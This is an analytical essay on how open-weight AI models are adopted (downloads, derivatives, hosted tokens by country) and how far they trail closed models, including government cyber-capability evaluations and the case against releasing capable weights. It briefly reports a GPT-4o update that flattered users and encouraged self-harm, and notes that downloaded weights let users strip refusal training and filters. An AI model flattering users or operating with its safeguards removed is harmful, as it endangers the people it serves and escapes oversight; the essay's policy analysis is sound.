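China probably published more notable open-weight models than the United States in 2025, but a count of releases does not show how many people use each model. Researchers estimate use from a model's downloads, the number of derivatives people make from it, and the amount of text it processes for customers of hosting services. Chinese models have overtaken American ones on all three measures, though the size of the lead varies widely.

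All of these measures count use by the model developer's country rather than the user's, so a programmer in Texas who downloads Alibaba's Qwen adds to China's total.

### What a download records

Most of the data come from Hugging Face. A model on the site usually consists of several files, and Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for only some of them, by default a small settings file. This stops a model stored in 50 files from counting as 50 downloads. But the site counts every request for a counted file, including those that fetch only information about it, so a program checking whether its saved copy is up to date can add to the total.

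Suppose three organisations use the same model for 30 days:

- A software company's automatic tests fetch it 50 times a day, which adds 1,500 downloads.
- A shop's server fetches it once every morning, which adds 30.
- A bank downloads it once and runs its own copy for 10,000 customers, which adds 1.

The daily download figures that Hugging Face gives publishers include repeat downloads by the same user. Lambert and Brand warn that automated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads OPT-125M during software tests, a small Meta model that few people still use for anything else.

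Other practices make download counts too low. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, so thousands of their customers may use a model without adding to its count. People can also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Counts that leave out ModelScope probably understate the use of Chinese models, especially within China.

Downloads of a repackaged model are counted under the account that uploaded the copy, not the original developer's. Many people run models on their own computers with LM Studio, a program that needs the weights in a suitable format. Volunteers convert popular models and upload them to an account called lmstudio-community. When someone downloads a converted copy of Qwen, the site adds the download to that account's total, not Alibaba's.

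Even the all-time download totals can go down. In a June 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user showed that the total for one Qwen 3.5 model had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. A Hugging Face staff member called it a known issue but did not explain the cause.

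### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user per model per day. The software company in the example would therefore add 30 downloads instead of 1,500, and the bank would still add one.

The study leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That reduces the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but keeps 97.6% of downloads, about 2.2 billion between June 2020 and August 2025. The study covers every kind of model on the site, including image generators and small text classifiers. It misses models that their owners deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data.

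Old models still get many downloads from software that nobody has updated, so the main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Longpre and colleagues also tried a six-month limit and no limit. With no limit, models from before 2023 accounted for a much larger share of downloads. The six-month limit gave the same broad trends as the one-year limit, but with sharper recent changes.

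American organisations had over 60% of downloads before late 2022. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the shares were:

| Uploader | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Individual users with no known organisation | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |

The DeepSeek and Qwen accounts supplied about 14 of the 17.1 percentage points in China's share of downloads. China leads the United States by only 1.3 points, while uploaders with no country identified account for 57.6% of downloads. The researchers chose not to guess where individual users live, to protect their privacy.

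The lead could easily disappear under another rule for assigning credit. Lmstudio-community alone has 16.4% of recent downloads and counts as an online group. If all of its downloads were of Chinese or American models, and American models made up more than 54% of them, then crediting the original developers would put the United States ahead:

15.8 + 0.54 × 16.4 = 24.7, against 17.1 + 0.46 × 16.4 = 24.6.

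Longpre and colleagues credit original developers in some of their charts. They trace a derivative back through its documented links until they reach a model with no known parent, so a download of the Berlin company's legal model would count for China. If a derivative has several parents, they follow the first one listed, and if it has none on record, the uploader keeps the credit. The 17.1% and 15.8% figures evidently do not use this method, because lmstudio-community tops the accompanying list of developers.

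The start date of the recent period also affects the result. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, just too early to be counted, while Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September, within the period. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded American language model in Lambert and Brand's data in May 2026, so including it might have put the United States ahead. Some older models are counted as recent. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among the recent models, presumably because someone uploaded it again in 2024.

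### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and models that only classify or search text, because small models of these kinds can get huge numbers of downloads without much influence on the development of AI. Longpre and colleagues cover a wider range of models, and text generators accounted for only 20.3% of 2025 downloads in their sample of the most popular ones.

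Lambert and Brand add up all downloads since November 2023 and group them by the developer's region. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American models in late July 2025.

Cumulative totals include all earlier downloads, so downloads from the latest year are a better measure of current use. In March 2025, China's cumulative total was 97 million downloads and the United States' was 177 million. Over the next 12 months, China gained about 1.05 billion and the United States about 546 million, a ratio of nearly two to one.

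Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their download data up to 10 July 2025, but not from the data they have collected themselves since then. Some of the apparent acceleration after that summer may therefore come from automated downloads that the earlier filter would have caught. The change affects both countries' figures, though perhaps not equally.

Qwen accounts for 942 million downloads, or 82% of China's total, and most of these are of its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models are easy to run on ordinary computers, but automatic tests also fetch them most often. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

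The ATOM Report gives two different totals for its data. It says that the models had "over 3 billion downloads" by March 2026, but also that cumulative downloads had reached 2.04 billion. The smaller number is the sum of the three regions:

1.15 + 0.723 + 0.163 = 2.04 billion.

Lambert and Brand do not explain the larger total. It may include the spikes they removed elsewhere, or models from developers they did not assign to a region. A later date could explain only part of the difference, because at February's rate of about 225 million downloads a month, the 2.04 billion total would have reached roughly 2.7 billion by 23 May, the date of the newest data in the report. For comparisons between countries, 2.04 billion is the figure to use.

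### Why China's share ranges from 17% to 56%

Longpre and colleagues also built a public dashboard, which shows a much larger Chinese lead than their paper. In late 2025, the dashboard showed China with 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States with 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. AI World cited a similar figure for China from the same dashboard, over 45%, and explained that it covers downloads in 2025, up to one year after each model's release.

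| | Longpre and colleagues, paper | Longpre and colleagues, dashboard | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 44.2% | 56% |
| United States | 15.8% | 27.9% | 35% |
| Individual users and online groups | 57.6% | 21.1% | Left out |
| Other countries | 9.5% | 6.8% | 8% |
| Period | August 2024 to August 2025 | 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | All kinds, created in that period | All kinds, under a year old | About 1,500 language models |
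| Repeat downloads | One per user per model per day | No limit | No limit, but no spikes before mid-July 2025 |

Much of the variation comes from uploaders without a country. Lambert and Brand chose models from known developers, so every download in their regional totals belongs to the United States, China or Europe. Removing individual users and online groups from the other two counts gives these shares:

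| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, paper | 40% | 37% |
| Longpre and colleagues, dashboard | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | 35% |

The dashboard's figures now match the ATOM Report's almost exactly. This is partly luck, because the two cover different models and periods. Both rely on Hugging Face's public counts.

The dashboard's numbers imply about 6.1 billion downloads of new models, whereas the paper has 2.2 billion for models of all ages over five years. Longpre and colleagues say that the dashboard's results differ "slightly" because public data are less precise than the internal records, but this considerably understates the difference. A few extra months cannot account for it, so most of the public count probably consists of repeat downloads. These seem to favour the companies' original uploads over converted copies, perhaps because automatic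 software usually fetches the originals, while a person using LM Studio needs to download a copy only once.

The public counts are also inconsistent. AI World reports that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand give 476 million for the entire Llama family from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand's removal of spikes could explain the difference, or AI World's dashboard may credit Meta for some derivatives.

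The paper's deduplicated data better indicate how many people choose a model, and in those data China was only just ahead in the year to August 2025. The ATOM Report is more recent and more relevant to language models, but its two-to-one ratio is for requests, and the ratio of users could be much smaller. In the revised version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues also warn against treating download shares as measures of geopolitical strength or commercial value.

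### Derivatives

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so automated traffic should distort derivative counts less than download counts. On Hugging Face, people who upload a derivative can add a tag that names the base model. Lambert and Brand count a tagged derivative if it has more than five downloads and its base model is on their list. They exclude copies that someone only converted to another format.

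The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share peaked at 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's models were popular, and then fell to 4%. That leaves about 26% for the United States. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives, so the Chinese lead depends almost entirely on one company.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on relations with China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the most for any model family. Luong argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. The count is evidence that many people build on Qwen, but it does not show whether Alibaba learns from their work.

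A filter of five downloads is easy to pass, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through it. They also say Qwen became the most popular base model as early as that month, but the spam may have affected that date. The later trend is much more reliable because it continued for over a year.

The count also omits derivatives that companies do not release. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* mentions that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one. A product like this may have far more users than most derivatives on Hugging Face. Small models probably have an advantage in the public count, since a student can fine-tune one at home.

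Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes a weekly chart of new models that labels popular derivatives by the location of the base model's developer. On that chart, a popular American derivative of Qwen would appear as Chinese.

### Queries through OpenRouter

Many users pay a hosting company to run a model instead of downloading it. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such hosts, records how many tokens each model processes. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most used open-weight models in each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

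Token counts measure actual use of a model, whereas downloads include copies that people install and forget. But one automated programming job can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions, so it is hard to estimate the number of users from token counts.

Counting only the top ten models also hides some use. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. A company with five models just below tenth place would also have a share of zero, even if together those models processed more text than the tenth-place model.

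Shares on OpenRouter change quickly because customers can switch models without installing anything:

| Developer | Peak or earlier share | Share in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi | 0% (before December 2025) | 27.2% |
| Meta | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% |

Xiaomi reached its share with a model it had released only the month before. It hardly appeared in the download figures at the time, so counting downloads alone would have missed it.

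Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it, arguing that it offers a limited choice of models to a limited group of users and that its results favour models without an API elsewhere. A large company that buys directly from Microsoft or Amazon, for instance, would not appear in the data. Lambert and Brand reply that the available measures all show the same trend. The measures do all show that Chinese models have gained, but they differ on which developer leads, since Qwen dominates downloads and DeepSeek had the largest share on OpenRouter.

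The 72.7% Chinese share covers only open-weight models. Most people who use AI through an API use closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The United States could therefore have a large lead overall even though China leads among open-weight models.

### Measuring concentration

A country can be ahead because it has many popular developers or because it has one very popular developer. Longpre and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists developed to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

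HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 if a single developer has every download and close to 0 if thousands of developers have equally small shares. For four developers with 25% each, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it rises to 0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52, because squaring gives large shares much more influence than small ones.

Downloads became much less concentrated among models, developers and countries after 2022, then began to concentrate again in 2025. The fall in concentration followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of people started to publish their own variations of it. Companies' share of downloads dropped from about 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share grew from 17% to 39%. Part of this shift reflects who uploaded the models rather than who developed them,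 because groups that repackage company models had over 22% of recent downloads. The recent rise in concentration comes mainly from DeepSeek and Qwen, and it appears whether the count includes models up to six months old or up to a year old.

The index is hard to interpret for countries. For August 2024 to August 2025, it is about 0.23, but half of that comes from counting all individual users as one country with 33.8% of downloads, and another quarter comes from counting online groups the same way. China and the United States together add only 0.05.

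Longpre and colleagues probably reversed their two values for 2021, which they give as about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. The United States had over 60% of downloads, so under the formula its share alone would put the country value above 0.6², or 0.36.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Total downloads favour small models and models that have been available for a long time. Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare a model with others of similar size at the same age:

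RAM = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the tenth-highest downloads after *t* days in its size class

There are seven size classes, and *t* can be 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 or 365 days. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-placed model at that age. Lambert and Brand compare each model with the tenth-placed one instead of the average because one extremely popular model can raise the average.

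OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had almost the same number of downloads after 90 days, but very different scores:

| Model | Size class | Downloads after 90 days | Tenth place | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 to 250 billion weights | 10.3 million | About 475,000 | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Over 250 billion weights | 10.4 million | About 1.09 million | 9.6 |

OpenAI's model scores more than twice as high because its class has fewer popular models. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most downloaded model in the class had 6.1 million. OpenAI's model is also among the smallest in the class, so it needs less memory than most of its competitors. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has about 120 billion weights, has the same two advantages and scored 19.4 after 14 days.

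The popularity of Qwen's existing models lowers the scores of its new ones. Seven of the ten most downloaded models with 1 to 5 billion weights are versions of Qwen, which raises the standard for the next Qwen model of that size. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days and scored 4.8, while gpt-oss-120b, in a larger size class, had 2.7 million and scored 13.1.

The American models also had more downloads than a Chinese model of almost the same size, so the metric alone does not explain their success. After 60 days, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 5.2 million, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is in the same class, had 3.2 million. RAM is useful for comparing models within a class. It does not show that American models are more popular overall, because a high score in a class with little competition may represent fewer users than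 a low score in another class.

Early scores can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, which gave it a score of 0.59. Lambert and Brand describe it as an underperformer. By 23 May 2026, less than three months later, it had 16 million downloads and was fourth in its class. Either many people adopted it late or automated software began downloading it.

### Figures after March 2026

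The ATOM Report's lists of popular models allow a rough update to 23 May 2026. They name the ten most downloaded models in each of the seven size classes. Adding up the 70 models by their developers' headquarters gives:

| Region | Downloads by 23 May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.45 billion | 62% |
| United States | 0.76 billion | 32% |
| Europe | 0.15 billion | 6% |

These totals leave out less popular models, so they are not directly comparable with the March figures, but they suggest that China's lead had not shrunk. One model with 2 billion weights, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, accounts for 207 million of the Chinese downloads.

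Lambert's team has since replaced its occasional updates with a free dashboard, updated daily, that shows downloads and derivatives by country and organisation. Interconnects announced it in August 2026 in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. It is the best place to find current totals, though the problems with public download counts also apply to it.

Nearly all of these figures come from Hugging Face, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a change in its counting rules. Both studies depended on records that Hugging Face chose to share, and four of Longpre's co-authors worked there. Researchers can save the public totals every day, as Lambert and Brand have done since July 2025, and look for sudden changes. But they cannot reproduce the count of one download per user per day without the company's internal records.

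## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Chinese open-weight models lead in downloads, but the most capable models are still closed. Researchers measure the distance in two ways. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. For a leading open-weight model released on day *D* with score *S*:

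lag = *D* − *T*, where *T* is the day when a closed model first scored at least *S*

gap = best closed score on day *D* − *S*

The lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached, and the gap is how far they score below the best closed model. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several hard benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), by an individual developer, matched it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points below the best closed model. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until July, the gap would probably have been smaller, but the lag would have been the same.

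The 3.4-month lag is how long the last step took. The next one could take longer, so an open-weight model may not reach 60 until more than 3.4 months after Fable 5.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The most cited estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score available that day.
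2. Find the most recent day on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since then.

The average lag was four months. To decide what counted as significantly better, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated all the scores. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because a model can count as caught up even when its estimated score is still lower. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

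Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored about 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the best closed score from 157.7 to 159.4. The gap in scores grew from about 6 points to 8, while the lag had grown by only three days.

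Over the whole period, the gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. There is no published confidence interval for the four months.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

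The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the October estimate averaged over score levels instead of days. The points are not quite comparable either, since OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October scores but less than 3 below in the May scores.

Before these estimates, Epoch AI's researchers had put the lag at about a year. That figure is now out of date, as is a comparison that Epoch last updated in February 2025. In that comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best downloadable model on a test of graduate-level science questions and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 20 percentage points.

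The lag is longer for models that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The lag also varies by ability. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so the result is better as an example of variation than as an estimate of the lag in visual reasoning generally.

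### Lags in cyber capability

Governments follow cyber capability closely because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

The first test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. In the network attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

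The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model as similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but compares its overall capability with that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, general ability | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
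| CAISI, general ability | About 6 months | Not in this assessment's summary |
| CAISI, cyber | About 4 months | Not in this assessment's summary |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | About 4 months | About 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months | About 7 months or more |

DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest lag in yaroslavvb's analysis, at 2.2 months. On the simulated network, it performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore slightly understates the DeepSeek model's lag. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders and security tools that a well-protected company would have.

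The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts would not help with a step that the model can never do, but they could shorten the lag for anyone limited by money.

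*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the ECI. This does not show that the lag has grown since July, because the two estimates use different tests.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. GLM-5.3 may not be as good at the task, however. It was available by August, so if Barry's lag runs from its release, it matches closed models from about February or earlier, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how people see the risks of its models.

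AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The table supports this warning, since CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber than overall.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The estimates differ even on whether the lag is shrinking. In yaroslavvb's analysis, it fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in recent releases. AISI put it at 6–10 months for most of 2025, then at 4–7 months. Epoch's average rose slightly.

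*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. A test that separates today's best models may be so hard that all 2023 models score close to zero, which makes their order largely chance. The current Artificial Analysis index has this problem. It ranked Solar Mini, a small 2024 model, above clearly stronger open-weight models, so yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand.

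The measured lag for DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the peak of nearly 10 months, depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model was level with Claude 3 Opus, which was then 9.8 months old. In the October 2025 edition of the ECI, it was well ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to score higher were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, from September 2024, which makes the lag about three and a half months. The steep fall in yaroslavvb's chart may therefore be partly a product of the index.

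AISI's comparison over time is more consistent because it chose the 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones. The comparison is the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, though only for cyber capability and two recent models. The institute does not assume that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Open-weight models can become more useful even when their lag behind closed models barely changes. A model several months behind the frontier is worth more to a business once frontier models are good enough for the job. Cloutier and his co-authors claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

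### Public and private benchmarks

The questions in many benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests improve. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models plausibly do more of this, because their models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. If so, the four-month estimate is too low.

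Z.ai's own claims for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. The company placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it at most two months behind Anthropic's models, since Opus 4.7 was two months old. CAISI then tested it on PortBench, a non-public benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

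CAISI's other results can be used to check whether private tests always show a larger gap. Differences in percentage points can mislead when scores are close to 100%, so the last column gives the ratio of the two models' odds of success (successes divided by failures). A ratio of 1 means the two models did equally well.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's odds |
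|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, software | No | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | Yes | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierScience, science | Yes | 74.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 |

The private test shows the largest gap, and the contrast between the two software tests is striking. But the public hacking tests show the next-largest gaps, so secrecy is not the only factor. Those tests are also hard, so GLM-5.2 has a lot of room to fall behind. On three public mathematics tests, by contrast, both models scored above 95%, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

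PortBench also sets a different kind of task from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported problems in existing programs. GLM-5.2 might be worse at rewriting whole programs even if nobody had trained on SWE-bench. A cleaner test would use new questions that match an old public benchmark in subject and difficulty. Without one, it is reasonable to treat four months as a low estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work, but a single private benchmark cannot show how many months to add.

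### Models on third-party hosts

Private tests might also overstate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A tester who wants to keep questions secret has good reason not to send them to the model's developer, who could train on them, so the tester may pay another company to host the model. Some hosts store the weights with fewer bits or set up the software badly, which makes the model's answers worse.

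The data behind the May estimate include versions of GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 that ran on the outside hosting services Together and Fireworks.

They cannot explain GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's tests, though. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, in the 8-bit format that Z.ai seems to use. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in the setup. GLM-5.2 was still about six months behind overall and far behind on PortBench. AISI did not use Z.ai's service either, and it too found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, using separate cyber tasks.

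Smaller details of a test can still affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to maximize each model's performance and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight ones.

### Distillation

The measured lag may also be too short if some developers train open-weight models on a closed model's answers, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. This training might teach a model to imitate good answers to common questions without teaching it to handle unusual ones, in which case its scores would rise faster than its ability.

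A distilled model should do well on familiar tests and fail on new or long tasks. GLM-5.2's results on PortBench fit that description, as does its stall at step 11 of the simulated attack. But both results would look the same if Z.ai had trained the model for public benchmarks without distillation. AISI also can't tell whether models stall because they lack the hacking skill for a step or because they can't sustain a long plan.

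To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to give the same new tasks to two models with equal public scores, one distilled and one not. The results above don't include such a comparison, so distillation is a possible but unproven reason for the longer lag on some tests.

Distillation can also pass on real ability. If a distilled model solves problems that neither it nor its teacher has seen, it has caught up at that kind of problem, however its developer trained it. The objection therefore justifies testing on new tasks, but not discounting every score a distilled model gets.

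### Unreleased closed models

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results. Closed developers sometimes don't release their best models or share them with only a few customers, so the best closed models may be further ahead than the index shows.

Leaving these models out affects the gap in scores more than the lag in time. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was about 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in CAISI's results, but about 36 points behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to a selected group. Including Mythos Preview doesn't change GLM-5.2's cyber lag of about four months, because that lag is measured from the release of Opus 4.6, which came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

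Counting unreleased models lengthens the lag only if one of them reached the open-weight model's level before any released model did. This probably happens often, since developers test new models internally before selling them. If a company had a model with Opus 4.6's abilities two months before Opus 4.6 was released, a four-month lag would become six. But developers of open-weight models also finish their models before publishing them, so a comparison of completion dates would have to move both dates back.

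Whether to count unreleased models when measuring the lag depends on the question. A business choosing between models can ignore those it cannot buy. But unreleased models matter to a government that wants to know how soon a new capability will spread after someone first develops it, and the published estimates of the lag are probably too short for this purpose.

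## The safety argument against releasing capable weights

Open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will therefore probably appear in a downloadable one fairly soon, unless developers choose not to publish it. The argument that they should sometimes make that choice has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it.
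3. The model adds materially to what attackers could already do.
4. The added harm outweighs the benefits of releasing the weights.

If all four are true of a model, its developer should keep the weights private. The argument applies to one model at a time, so someone can accept it for a future model that is very good at hacking and still welcome the release of Olmo 3.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought that openness had done more good than harm until then, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But they worried about the next generation, and advised developers not to release some of those models "at least initially", since society might later become better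 able to cope with them.

The argument's current form is more cautious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks with guidance from over 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the Canadian think tank IISD, highlights the report's finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, which is the argument's second premise. The report leaves the fourth premise open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites it as saying that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Tse's co-authors come from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

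### Release cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI deleted its own copy from Hugging Face, the model would be harder to find, but existing copies would still work. A court order in one country would not apply to copies in another, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

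Developers also cannot make anyone install a correction. Seger and her co-authors point out that people update ordinary software because updates fix faults that could harm them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Products that other companies have built on the model may keep its flaws too.

Hardly anyone disputes this premise, but it shows only that a developer can't take back a dangerous model it published by mistake, whereas it can later publish a harmless one it withheld. This is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain and waiting produces better information, but not a reason to wait forever. During the delay, the people who would have used the model go without it.

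### Removing safeguards

A company with a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate filters on questions and answers, and watching for suspicious customers, whose accounts it can close. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, and the company never sees the requests.

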